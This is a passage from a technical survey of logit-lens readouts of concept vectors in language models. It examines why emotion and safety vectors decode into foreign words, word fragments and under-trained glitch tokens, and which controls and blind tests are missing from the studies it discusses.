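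Wang and colleagues did the extra training with a small trainable component attached to a single layer, then recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example. These 20 vectors pointed along almost the same line. They scaled each vector to length 1, averaged them, and applied the unembedding matrix directly. The original model's output takes the place of the overall mean, so the result describes what the training changed rather than how one category differs from others.

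The top ten tokens for the safety vector at layer 22, translated into English where necessary, were "reduce", "less", "if", "lowering", "reduction", "cautious", "reductions", "lowering" again, "cautions" and "clarinet". Five of the ten were originally in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada, Hindi and Russian. Wang and colleagues also counted by hand the related tokens in the top ten for both safety and risk at layers 20 to 29. Many layers gave readable lists, and the share of related tokens tended to be higher at layers where training had worked better.

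The other tasks gave no readable lists. In one, the model learned the distances from an unnamed city to named ones and identified the city. In another, it learned a numerical function from inputs and outputs and could then describe it. We might expect a vector for Tokyo to be easier to read than one for safety, because the city has an obvious name.

Depth may be part of the reason. Vectors from early layers usually decode badly, and the best layer was 22 for the safety task but 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2. Also, the vectors may not point along the model's usual direction for the concept. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors directly for the function task, these had very low cosine similarity to the difference between the activations for the function's real description and its code name. Vectors trained from different random starts also had little in common with one another.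 Quite different vectors can apparently produce the same behaviour, and they need not all lie near the right word's row in the unembedding matrix.

### How often the emotion's own word appears

The printed lists cover only some of the emotions, so they don't show how well the method works on the rest. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, tested all 171 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model with separate input and output matrices. Hong followed the design of the Claude study, using 205,200 stories and taking vectors from layer 21 of 32. The emotion's own word was among the 20 highest-scoring tokens for 57 of the 171 emotions, or 33 percent.

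This is far above chance. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so if the tokens were in random order, we would expect less than one success across all 171 emotions. But the count depends heavily on which forms of a word are accepted. Hong's first version found only 9 successes because it searched for words such as "excited" without a leading space, while the lists contained them with the space. Accepting either form raised the count more than sixfold with the same vectors.

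It is also unclear how many emotions could have passed. If the tokenizer splits an emotion's word into pieces, the whole word can't appear in the list. Hong suggests that this explains the other two-thirds, but doesn't report how many of the 171 words are single tokens. If this were the full explanation, every single-token word must have passed, which seems unlikely.

Hong counts the result as a success because it exceeds a threshold of 20 emotions, but gives no reason for that number. A second check compared token scores over the whole vocabulary for five pairs of opposite emotions, such as happy and sad. All five pairs had negative dot products, so opposite emotions tend to shift token scores in opposite directions. That is reassuring about the vectors, but two lists of meaningless tokens could also have a negative dot product.

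Elsewhere, Hong's report gives cosine similarities from −1.5 to 2.0, although a cosine can't lie outside −1 to 1. Hong attributes this range to Llama's larger activations, but a cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length, so the plots must show some other quantity. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong's shorter web version, repeats the same range and explanation. The error shouldn't affect the count of 57, which depends only on the order of the tokens, but the count still needs an independent check.

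### What each way of scoring misses

Hong's measure and Hollowell's median rank both score readouts by the emotion's own word. This is easy to automate, covers every emotion, and requires little judgment. But the rest of the list doesn't affect the result, so a list with "guilty" at the top followed by four meaningless fragments would get a perfect score.

How Gemma compares with Claude on the printed lists depends on what counts as a match. The emotion's exact word is in the top five for 7 of Claude's 12 emotions but only 3 of Gemma's. If we also accept words and fragments with the same root, such as "happiness" or "happ" for "happy", both models score 8 out of 12. Gemma's lists are still clearly noisier, because of the unrelated tokens in the other places.

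Hollowell's median ranks also can't be compared directly with the printed lists, because their calculation includes the final normalisation. We therefore can't use the median rank of about 3,900 at layer 24 to judge how high the emotion words rank in the direct projection.

Wang and colleagues counted the relevant tokens in the top ten, which takes the whole list into account but depends on what the judge accepts. In the printed safety list, "cautious" and "cautions" clearly fit, giving a score of 2 out of 10. If words about reducing something also count, because safety often means reducing risk, the score rises to 8. One of those eight is the Russian token "пони". The language model Wang and colleagues used translated it as "lowering" or "reduction", which is plausible because several Russian words for lowering begin that way, but as a whole word it means "pony". The neighbouring tokens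 make "lowering" the better guess, although a judge who expected a list about ponies could defend the other reading.

Judging by eye has the same weakness. About a quarter of the 60 top tokens that Sofroniew and colleagues printed are pieces of words, which readers have to complete with the label in view. Under "afraid", they would read "trem" as "tremble", though it could equally be "tremendous", and only the label "loving" keeps them from reading "treas" as the start of "treason". The usual completions are probably right, since whole words in the same lists support many of them. But nobody has measured how often readers could complete the tokens in an unrelated list to fit the label.

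### The controls that nobody has run

None of these studies asked people to judge the lists without knowing the labels, and none reported lists for random directions or for centroids of stories randomly assigned to emotions. Apart from Hong's count, Hollowell's ranks and the hand-counted shares for risk and safety, the evidence that readouts name the concept consists of researchers looking at a few lists and finding that the words make sense.

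Hollowell did use random directions as a control, but for a different question. Among the tokens in ordinary text where each emotion vector was most active, about half were numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words. For 200 random directions the share was 66 percent, so the emotion vectors did better than chance, which the first figure alone would not have shown.

Reading out random directions would show how high the top scores are when there is nothing to find. The scores in the printed safety list run from 0.07 to 0.08, and Wang and colleagues describe such scores in one place as cosine similarities. If the rows of the unembedding matrix were randomly oriented, the largest cosine between a row and any fixed vector would be about 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B, much as in Gemma 2 27B. So if the printed scores are cosines, they are barely higher than chance would produce, and chance is enough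 to explain "clarinet". The list is still meaningful because its words fit together, and a random direction would be very unlikely to put eight words about reduction and caution in the top ten.

Shuffling the labels would be a stricter test than using random directions. A researcher would assign the stories to the 171 emotions at random, keeping the topics balanced, and then average, subtract and project as usual. The resulting vectors would contain leftover noise from real activations, so they would resemble a failed readout more closely than random directions do. If readers still thought some of the words fit the assigned emotions, that would show how generous their judgements were.

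A blind test, which would need no new vectors, could ask a rater to match the 12 unlabelled lists to the 12 emotion words. Someone guessing at random would get one right on average, and four or more only about 2 percent of the time. The rater would probably do very well on Claude's lists. On Gemma's, "loving" and "surprised" would be harder to match, though the rater might still get them by elimination.

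The same test with all 171 emotions would be much harder, because many of them are near-synonyms. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are nearly identical, so their lists should be too. Even Claude's list for "afraid" ("panic", "trem", "terror", "paran" and "Terror") would suit "terrified" at least as well. The test could therefore have two scores, one for choosing the exact emotion and one for choosing the right family. The printed lists suggest that readouts often identify the family, but they give little evidence that a reader could distinguish the emotions within it.

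## Why do words from other languages appear, and when do they carry meaning?

Claude wrote the stories behind Gemma's emotion vectors in English, yet the list for "loving" contains the Portuguese word for "hearts" and the list for "guilty" contains the Spanish word for "posters". The Portuguese word fits its emotion, so discarding both words as noise would lose information. The Spanish word doesn't fit, and a reader who treats it as meaningful has to invent a link between guilt and posters.

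Gemma's vocabulary covers many languages, so an idea can have a dozen or more rows in the unembedding matrix. If a concept vector represents tenderness rather than the English word for it, the rows for translations of that word may score about as high as the English row.

### Subtracting the mean also subtracts English

Centring removes whatever the activations for all the categories share. When every story is in English, that includes the part that makes English words more likely, so the concept vectors no longer favour English words over words from other languages.

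In the example below, the first coordinate stands for tenderness and the second for English. The "loving" centroid is (2, 5) and the overall mean is (1, 5), so the concept vector is (1, 0).

| Token | Row | Raw score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tenderness" | (1, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| "table" | (0, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| "ternura" (Portuguese for "tenderness") | (1, −1) | −3 | 1 |

Before centring, "table" scores higher than the Portuguese word for tenderness because "table" is English. After centring, the Portuguese and English words for tenderness score equally. If this account is right, centred lists should contain more foreign words than raw ones, which a researcher could check by counting. Centring with a multilingual reference corpus should produce fewer foreign words than centring with an English one. The multilingual mean contains less of what English texts share, so subtracting it leaves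 some of the push towards English in the vector.

### Evidence that models share meaning across languages

The account depends on meaning and language being at least partly separate in the middle layers. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 while it repeated or translated single words. Even when neither the input nor the output was English, the middle layers decoded to the English word, and only layers near the end decoded to the word in the required language.

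Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended this to ordinary text. They compared the activations at the end of 5,260 English sentences with those at the end of their professional Chinese translations. In the middle layers, the activations were clearly more similar for a sentence and its translation than for unrelated sentences. This held for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which learned mostly from English, for Baichuan 2, which learned mostly from Chinese, and for BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced.

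They also ran Llama 3 on Chinese Wikipedia sentences and compared the scores of the next Chinese token and its English translation. Neither scored above chance in the early layers. The English token scored higher from about layer 17 until layer 31 of 32.

Similar vectors don't prove that the model uses what they share. To test this, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied activations between two runs of Llama 2 7B. In the first run, the model was translating "book" from German to Italian, and in the second, "lemon" from French to Chinese. When they replaced the final token's activation in the second run with the one from the first at layers up to 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16, it produced "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", and after that "libro", the Italian word for "book". The output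 language therefore entered this activation at an earlier layer than the concept, and one could change without the other. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Constanza Fierro and others found the reverse when models recalled facts.

Their next experiment used an average. If an activation is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, then averaging over k languages gives

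z_C + (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k) / k,

which leaves the concept intact and blurs the language. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a muddle. Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a word such as "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages. They then inserted the average into the prompt that translates from French to Chinese. The probability of the correct Chinese word for "book" rose above its level with a single source prompt. Averaging over prompts in one fixed pair of languages gave no such rise, so the gain didn't come simply from using more prompts. They found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

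Chinese was among the five input languages, which weakens the result because one of the averaged activations came from the Chinese word that the model then had to produce. In a second experiment, which partly addresses this problem, Dumas and colleagues had the model define the averaged concept. Overall, the averages gave slightly better definitions than single languages did. When the definition had to be in French, none of the averaged prompts contained French.

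The experiments by Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts and didn't include words without a close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The translations of some emotion words may also cover different ranges of feelings, so they may share less of a common vector than the translations of "book" do.

Attempts to steer a model in one language with words from another provide weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama 3's activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish texts. The average sentiment score rose from 0.143 to 0.159, compared with 0.175 for a vector made from the Spanish words. The scores varied by about 0.03 between random seeds, so the English effect could be chance. For Chinese texts, the English vector left the score almost unchanged, and the vector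 made from Chinese words lowered it when it should have raised it. These figures hardly support Wu and colleagues' description of the cross-lingual steering as consistently successful.

### The model's own preferred language

Foreign words in a list can reflect the model's training more than the texts. When Wu and colleagues ran Baichuan 2 on English sentences, its middle layers favoured Chinese tokens. A readout from such a model could be full of Chinese words even when the texts are English stories. Similarly, Qwen3-VL gave Chinese words for photographs of faces, which are not in any language.

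To measure this preference, Wu and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in each language in a large web corpus. From these counts they calculated the probability p(z | w) that an occurrence of token w belongs to language z, treating all the languages as equally common. The share of language z at a given layer is then proportional to

Σ_w p(z | w) × p_lens(w),

where p_lens(w) is the probability that the logit lens gives to token w. A token that occurs in several languages is thus divided between them.

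Dividing tokens in this way is useful because a token often doesn't belong to just one language. "Sur", which is near the bottom of Claude's list for "guilty", could be the start of "surprise", the French for "on" or the Spanish for "south". *LinguaMap* (2026) avoids this problem by joining the decoded tokens into whole words before identifying their language. The tokens in a readout can't be joined this way because they are separate entries in a ranking.

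Centring should remove the part of the preference that is the same for every category, but it can't remove a preference that comes from how the concepts are arranged. If the direction for anger in a model trained mostly on Chinese is closer to the row for the Chinese word than to the row for "anger", the Chinese word will rank higher whether or not the mean is subtracted, because of the model's vocabulary rather than anything in the stories.

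BLOOM's middle layers represented translated sentences similarly, but the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. A model can therefore share meaning across languages in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode into words, which is a reason not to rely too much on the decoded words. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) separates methods that decode an activation into tokens from methods that compare its position with activations from texts in known languages. Only the first kind assumes that the unembedding matrix can decode activations from the layer being studied, so the second can serve as a check.

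### Many scripts without a common meaning

A list with words from five languages may look like evidence of a language-independent concept. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) interpret some of their lists this way in *Translation Heads*. They studied attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block that each add their own output to the residual stream.

To find the heads that matter for translation, they gave the models five example translations followed by a new sentence, then corrupted the examples in one of two ways. They put the example translations into assorted wrong languages to identify "language heads", which help the model choose the output language. They replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language to identify "translation heads", which help it preserve the meaning. They then averaged the output of the top head of each kind over many prompts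 and projected the average through the unembedding matrix. The table shows the first three tokens for English to Portuguese in four sizes of Gemma 3.

| Parameters | Translation head | Language head |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | "Benutzer" (German, "user"), "Fach" (German, "subject"), "Corresponding" | "Benutzer", "XNUMX", "Corresponding" |
| 1 billion | Russian words for "on", "not" and "in" | "uma", "não", "mais" (Portuguese, "a", "not", "more") |
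| 4 billion | "í", "ś", "ū" | "Brazilian", "Portuguese", "Brazil" |
| 12 billion | "Vegetation", a Chinese character for "fortress", a Greek word for "in the" | "mesmo", "pessoas" (Portuguese, "same", "people"), "mencion" |

The token lists for the smallest model are noise. In models with 1 billion parameters or more, the translation head's lists mix scripts such as Cyrillic, Arabic, Thai and Chinese, and many of the same tokens recur whatever the target language. Lasnier and colleagues take this as support for their view that the head represents equivalence of meaning independently of language.

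The lists are weak evidence for that view, because the words have no meaning in common. Gemma's vocabulary contains many scripts, so even a vector unrelated to any word would probably produce a mixture of scripts. In the 1-billion model, most tokens are very common words such as "not", "in" and "this". Lasnier and colleagues decoded the average output without subtracting a baseline, so these words may come from the kind of offset that centring removes. That explanation is less likely for the 12-billion model, where the head's average output had almost no similarity to its average on ordinary web text. But translation doesn't explain why "Vegetation", "Planting" and "Plants" recur in the lists for all five target languages.

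Their experiments on the model's behaviour are much stronger evidence. Adding the average outputs of about 1 percent of each kind of head made the 12-billion-parameter model translate about as well as an explicit instruction did. When they added only the translation heads' outputs, the model sometimes translated an English sentence correctly but into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. The translation vectors therefore seem to carry something like "preserve the meaning", although the decoded word "Vegetation" doesn't suggest this.

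The language heads have more readable lists, but these can mislead in another way. For Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter model's list also includes "Recife", "João" and "soccer", and for Swahili it begins with "Tanzania", "African", "Africa" and "Kenya". The prompts contained the same general collection of sentences for every target language, but a reader who didn't know that would probably guess that the texts were about Brazilian football or African countries. The list for a centroid of texts in one language could likewise include place names that reflect the language and not the topic.

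The words decoded from a language head also aren't always in the target language. Lasnier and colleagues write that the words match the target language across model sizes and directions, but in the 12-billion-parameter model, the Swahili list is mostly Malay or Indonesian, Japanese and Polish. Its only clear Swahili word is "kuwa" ("to be").

### One mean for each language

Researchers who collect texts in several languages can subtract a separate mean for each one. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured how much this helps in NLLB-200, a Meta model that translates between 200 languages. Mathewson took 101 basic concepts, such as "water", "dog" and "night", in 135 languages, and recorded the vector that the model's encoder, the half that reads the input, produces for each word. Each vector is then a sum of four parts:

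vector = grand mean + concept shift + language shift + remainder.

The main measure is how strongly the vectors cluster by concept. Taking distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity, it is

clustering = (average distance between the centroids of different concepts) / (average distance between translations of the same concept).

For words on their own, the ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 Mathewson got after shuffling the concept labels within each language. Subtracting one global mean raised the ratio to 1.76, and subtracting a separate mean for each language raised it to 2.46. Shared spellings don't explain the improvement, because the ratio reached 2.60 when Mathewson counted only pairs of languages with different scripts.

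Mathewson also placed each word in the same English sentence, "I saw a … near the river", and averaged the activations only over the word's own positions.

| | Word alone | Word in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to concept | 44.7 percent | 64.4 percent |
| Variance due to language | 25.7 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Remainder | 29.6 percent | 31.8 percent |
| Clustering, raw | 1.15 | 2.25 |
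| Clustering, one mean per language | 2.46 | 2.69 |

The shared sentence removed most of the language differences before any subtraction.

Every concept in Mathewson's collection appeared once in every language, and in such a balanced collection, subtracting a global mean gives the same concept vectors as subtracting per-language means. The rise in the clustering ratio from 1.76 to 2.46 therefore doesn't mean that per-language centring would improve a readout by the same amount. The average distance between translations fell from 0.574 to 0.411, but multiplying each distance by its clustering ratio gives about 1.01 both times, so the distance between concept centroids stayed the same.

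The choice of mean affects the readout when the languages are unbalanced. If language ℓ makes up a share p_c(ℓ) of the texts in category c and p(ℓ) of the whole collection, a global mean leaves

Σ_ℓ (p_c(ℓ) − p(ℓ)) × shift_ℓ

in the concept vector. Suppose that a collection is half French and half English, but the guilt texts are 90 percent French. The two language shifts are then equal and opposite, and the leftover is 0.8 times the French shift. For single words in NLLB-200, a typical language shift is about 0.76 times as long as a typical concept shift, the square root of 25.7 / 44.7. The leftover would then be about 0.6 times as long as the concept itself, easily enough to fill the list for guilt with French words. If 60 percent of the guilt texts were French, it would be about 0.15 times as long.

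It therefore makes sense to use a separate mean for each language whenever the balance is in doubt, as long as each language covers several categories in similar proportions.

These proportions may not hold for the models in the emotion studies. NLLB-200's training rewards it for giving translations similar vectors, while a general language model only learns to predict text. Each input to NLLB-200 includes a language tag, which could enlarge the language shift. The encoder's vectors go to a separate decoder, and Mathewson didn't turn them into token lists. The low figure of 3.8 percent comes from an English sentence with one foreign word in it, whereas a French story surrounds every word with more French.

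Some concepts also align much more closely across languages than others. After Mathewson subtracted the global mean and removed the three strongest directions of variation, the average similarity between translations was 0.91 for "night" but only 0.12 for "louse". Pronouns averaged 0.45 and words for people 0.77. A single vector shared across languages therefore summarizes some concepts better than others.

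### Translate first, then judge

Foreign tokens can carry meaning, so a reader should translate all of them before deciding whether a list makes sense. For example, the top three tokens for the safety vector that Wang and colleagues extracted from Gemma 3 12B are in Chinese, Kannada and Hindi. They look like the mixed scripts of the translation heads, but when translated, the first two match the words for reduction further down the list.

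The translation heads' lists lack this agreement in meaning. Spelling cannot easily explain it, since the Chinese, Kannada and English words have no letters in common. Repetition of words from the training examples could still play a part if those words and their translations have similar rows. The eight fitting tokens cover only two ideas, reduction and caution, so counting tokens alone overstates their variety.

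The translator should see each token without the category label or the rest of the list, and should give every common meaning. Otherwise the translator may pick whichever meaning fits the label or the other tokens. One Russian token, for example, could be a piece of "lowering" or the whole word "pony". Words that look English need the same care, since "Gift" is German for "poison" and would mean something quite different in a list for disgust than in one for gratitude. Some foreign tokens will have no useful translation because they are fragments or under-trained entries.

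Filtering the list to English is quicker but can remove the best evidence. It would delete five of the ten safety tokens, including the top two, and four of those five fit the concept. In a model that favours Chinese, it could delete almost everything relevant. A Latin-alphabet filter would still keep the Spanish word "carteles".

Filtering can also make a list look better than it is. Each deleted token makes room for one from further down the ranking, so five sensible English words might come from the top six places or from the top four hundred. A filtered list should therefore show each word's original rank.

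## Why do word fragments and meaningless tokens appear, and how can they be told from signal?

Translation helps explain only one of the four odd tokens in Gemma's list for "guilty". "Carteles" is an ordinary Spanish word, but "irée" looks like the end of a French word such as "soirée", "etl" isn't a word in any common language, and the Korean syllable is so rare that the model may hardly have seen it. Whether such tokens carry any information about guilt depends on how they entered the vocabulary and how their rows in the unembedding matrix changed during training.

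### How a vocabulary acquires fragments

Most language models have a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes or characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words become single tokens, while rarer words remain split into several.

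The algorithm also keeps the shorter tokens it has joined into longer ones. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, give the example of " TheNitrome", a GPT-2 token left over from the longer token " TheNitromeFan", a username. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, cites an estimate that such leftovers make up about 10 percent of the tokens in major tokenizers. Some tokens are smaller than a character, because most non-English characters take two to four bytes and a token may contain only some of those bytes. These tokens usually appear in a readout as a question mark in a black diamond.

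A fragment near the top of a list may be the start of a word that fits the concept. It may also be the closest match for a concept that has no token of its own, or it may be unrelated.

### Beginnings and endings of words

"Desper" begins "desperate", "desperately", "desperation" and very little else, so it is almost as informative as a whole word. A researcher can measure this by running the model's own tokenizer over a large corpus and counting how often the fragment occurs in each word. The fragment can count as a match if nearly all its occurrences come from the "desperate" family, but not if they are spread over dozens of unrelated words.

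Word endings are less reliable evidence than word beginnings. Training shapes a token's output row mainly through the positions where that token comes next. For "desper", those are positions where the model is about to write about desperation. An ending such as "licate", which is in Gemma's list for "loving", comes next only after the model has written the start of the word, when the earlier letters largely determine the rest. "Licate" could also complete either "delicate", which fits "loving", or an unrelated word such as "replicate".

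Still, models can associate an ending strongly with its word. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found 241 tokens that OpenAI's models had trouble repeating in isolation. Many were parts of familiar words. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat "ysics", it answered "physics", and for "ignty" it answered "sovereignty".

### Concepts without a token of their own

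Most words are split into several tokens. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most models, less than 1 percent of the words in Open Multilingual WordNet, a multilingual dictionary database, are single tokens. The share must be much higher for common English emotion words, but many concepts can appear in a readout only as fragments.

The pieces don't determine the word, because their order matters. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad". A list containing both tokens would fit either word, and so would the average of their two rows. Valois and colleagues therefore represent a word as a frame, the ordered sequence of its tokens' rows. They first subtract the average row, which they treat as a meaningless offset. Leaving aside a rescaling of the dot product, the similarity of two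 words A and B is

similarity(A, B) = (a_1 · b_1 + a_2 · b_2 + …) / √(k_A k_B),

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of tokens and the sum stops at the end of the shorter word.

This works for comparing words with each other but adds little to a readout. A concept vector is a single vector, so k_A is 1 and only the first term remains. "Admit" would get the score of "ad" divided by √2, as would every other two-token word whose first token is "ad".

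A single activation can still contain enough information to identify a longer name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) studied names in news text, 87 percent of which had two or more tokens. They gave the model only the activation at a name's last token and a trained vector that prompts the model to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of the names exactly. For random three-token sequences, the figure was only 9 percent, so the models don't simply store the last few tokens. How often a name occurred in training text mattered more than its number of tokens. A poor token list may therefore reflect the limits of the vocabulary rather than a lack of information in the vector.

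In August 2026, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, proposed a way to rank longer phrases alongside tokens. They call it the Concept Lens, and it has three steps:

1. **Find clues.** A token-level lens, such as the Jacobian lens, ranks the vocabulary for an activation. For a Llama 3.1 8B prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, "black" came eighth.
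2. **Propose phrases.** The model completes each clue into possible concepts, such as "black hole".
3. **Score them.** Each phrase goes into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The researchers collect activations from the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual background at each position, and average. They compare the result with the original activation.

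The third step closely resembles the recipe for a concept vector. To check it, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in five models and split each in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". They then compared the vector for the split word with the Jacobian-lens vectors for all 500 whole words. The correct whole word ranked first 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the time. It ranked first at most 66.8 percent of the time when they instead used the vector for the first fragment or the average of both fragments.

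The full method was less reliable. On 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts per model, it ranked the hidden phrase in the top ten an average of 36.6 or 54.5 percent of the time, depending on the token-level lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80.2 and 98.8 percent. The method therefore fails mainly because the model often doesn't propose the right phrase.

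These tests used activations from single prompts, but a researcher could also build a vector for each of several hundred emotion words and phrases and compare them with the concept vector for guilt. The resulting list would contain no fragments, but it also couldn't include any concept the researcher hadn't chosen in advance. If all the candidates were emotions, even a vector for night-time would seem to describe an emotion.

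Feucht, Wallace and Bau, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, use the name "concept lens" for a different method, which separates a word's meaning from its written form. They built the concept lens matrix from the attention heads in Llama 2 7B that copy a word's meaning, and the token lens matrix from the heads that copy text literally. On analogies between countries and their capitals, the concept lens raised the best accuracy from around 50 percent with unmodified activations to about the level the model reached when asked directly. On analogies using pairs such as "code" and "coding", the token lens raised accuracy from around 30 to around 80 percent.

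Multiplying a concept vector by the concept-lens matrix before projecting it might therefore remove fragments that match only in spelling. Feucht and colleagues didn't test this on averaged activations. The multiplication could also remove spelling information that belongs to the category, for example when a researcher compares formal with informal spelling.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

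Some tokens have rows that reflect almost nothing about their use. Rumbelow and Watkins found such tokens by a procedure that resembles a readout. They clustered the token embeddings of GPT models with k-means, which represents each cluster by its centroid. To find out what a cluster was about, they looked up the token closest to its centroid. The same few strange tokens kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most of them didn't belong to the cluster whose centroid they were closest to.

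Many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average of the whole vocabulary, although Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that they had the shortest embeddings. Being close to the average puts them near many cluster centroids. Suppose that an ordinary token is 1 unit from the average, a strange token is 0.06 units from it, and a centroid is 0.4 units from it. The strange token is then at most 0.46 units from the centroid. An ordinary token in the cluster is 0.92 units away if its direction from the average has a cosine of 0.4 with the centroid's.

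The tokens also caused odd behaviour. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT output "distribute", and GPT-3 responded to some similar requests with insults. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that caused problems. They classed 133 as "truly weird"; the other 241 included word endings such as "ysics". They suggested that the text used to build the vocabulary included web shops, game logs and Reddit threads that the developers later left out of the training text. Several of the tokens are usernames from a Reddit community devoted to counting upwards.

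In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins found that the position of the strange tokens depends on the model:

| Model | Distance of a typical token from the vocabulary average | Distance of many strange tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | about 1.53 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | from 0.06 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | about 3.33 |

This difference matters for readouts because they use dot products, not distances. A row close to the average row gets a score close to the average score, so it can't reach the top of a list. In GPT-2 XL, the strange tokens are almost twice as far from the average as a typical token, so their scores can be extreme. Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't explain why GPT-2 XL differs, but suggested its embeddings may have had different starting values.

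### Why unused tokens rise together

The training rule gives unused tokens something in common. Let h be the normalised final vector at some position in the training text, p_t the probability the model gives to token t there, and y_t a number that is 1 if t really comes next and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the training step changes the token's row by

change in u_t = −η (p_t − y_t) h,

where η is a small step size. If t never occurs, y_t is always 0, so every step subtracts a small positive multiple of h. After many steps the row is approximately

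u_t ≈ (starting value) − c h̃,

where c is positive and h̃ is a weighted average of the model's final vectors. Since h̃ is similar for all unused tokens, their rows drift in the same direction. Land and Bartolo describe this as moving away from the model's mean output vector, following earlier work by Daniel Biś and others. The drift is useful to the model, because it gives these tokens very low scores in ordinary text.

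Unlike ordinary text, a concept vector can point away from h̃. In the example below, h̃ is (10, 0), and two unused tokens started near zero and drifted by −0.2 times h̃.

| Token | Row | Score for concept vector (0.5, 1) | Score for concept vector (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "guilt" | (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Unused token A | (−1.9, 0.2) | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| Unused token B | (−2.1, −0.1) | −1.15 | 0.95 |

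Both concept vectors have the same amount of guilt in the second coordinate. With the second vector, though, both unused tokens rank above "guilt".

Centring the activations doesn't prevent this, because the categories can still differ along h̃. The emotion vectors sum to zero, so if some point towards h̃, others must point away from it. We would then expect unused tokens to appear at the top of some emotions' lists and at the bottom of others. This might explain why Gemma's list for "proud" is clean while its list for "guilty" is mostly noise. To test this, a researcher could average the rows of known unused tokens and check whether the emotions with the worst lists score highest on that average.

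There is some evidence from GPT-2 XL that unused tokens rise as a group. Jorgensen and colleagues found that, before centring, the top of the layer 1 list for sports contained control characters, other unprintable symbols and "InstoreAndOnline". Land and Bartolo confirmed that "InstoreAndOnline" is under-trained in this model and found that almost all the control characters appear untrained in GPT-2. Rumbelow and Watkins found many control characters among the rows farthest from the vocabulary average in GPT-2 XL, nearly all at the same distance. Centring replaced the symbols in the sports list with words such as "fists", so in this case most of what raised the symbols was also present in the baseline.

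### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo use the shared drift to test for unused tokens. They average the rows of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later, and rank the vocabulary by cosine similarity to that average. For models with separate input and output matrices, they use the length of the input embedding instead. An unused token's input embedding receives no training signal, so it either stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, which makes parameters slightly smaller at each training step.

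They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens, and count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1 percent. In OLMo 1.7 7B, whose training text is public, they found 191 such tokens when they tested almost the whole vocabulary and 175 when they tested only the top 2 percent.

| Model | Tokens tested | Under-trained tokens confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
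|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 0.13 percent |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31 percent |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23 percent |
| Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 0.03 percent |

Pythia probably has so few under-trained tokens because its vocabulary was built from the same text the model was trained on. The figure for Gemma 2B is probably too low, since most of the tokens tested failed and there are likely to be more outside the top 2 percent. Gemma's under-trained tokens include fragments in many scripts, translations of "stock photos", and words spelled with the long s (ſ), an old form of the letter.

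These are first-generation Gemma models, but Gemma 2 also has 256,000 tokens, so its vocabulary may well contain similar entries. If 1 percent of the vocabulary is under-trained, five randomly chosen tokens have about a 5 percent chance of including at least one under-trained token and about a 0.1 percent chance of including two or more. So if the strange tokens in Gemma's worst emotion lists are under-trained, a shared direction explains them better than chance does.

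Miyashita describes several newer detectors, all of which require running the model. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of token embeddings, GlitchProber trains a classifier on the model's internal activations, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.

### Old spellings in Gemma's unembedding matrix

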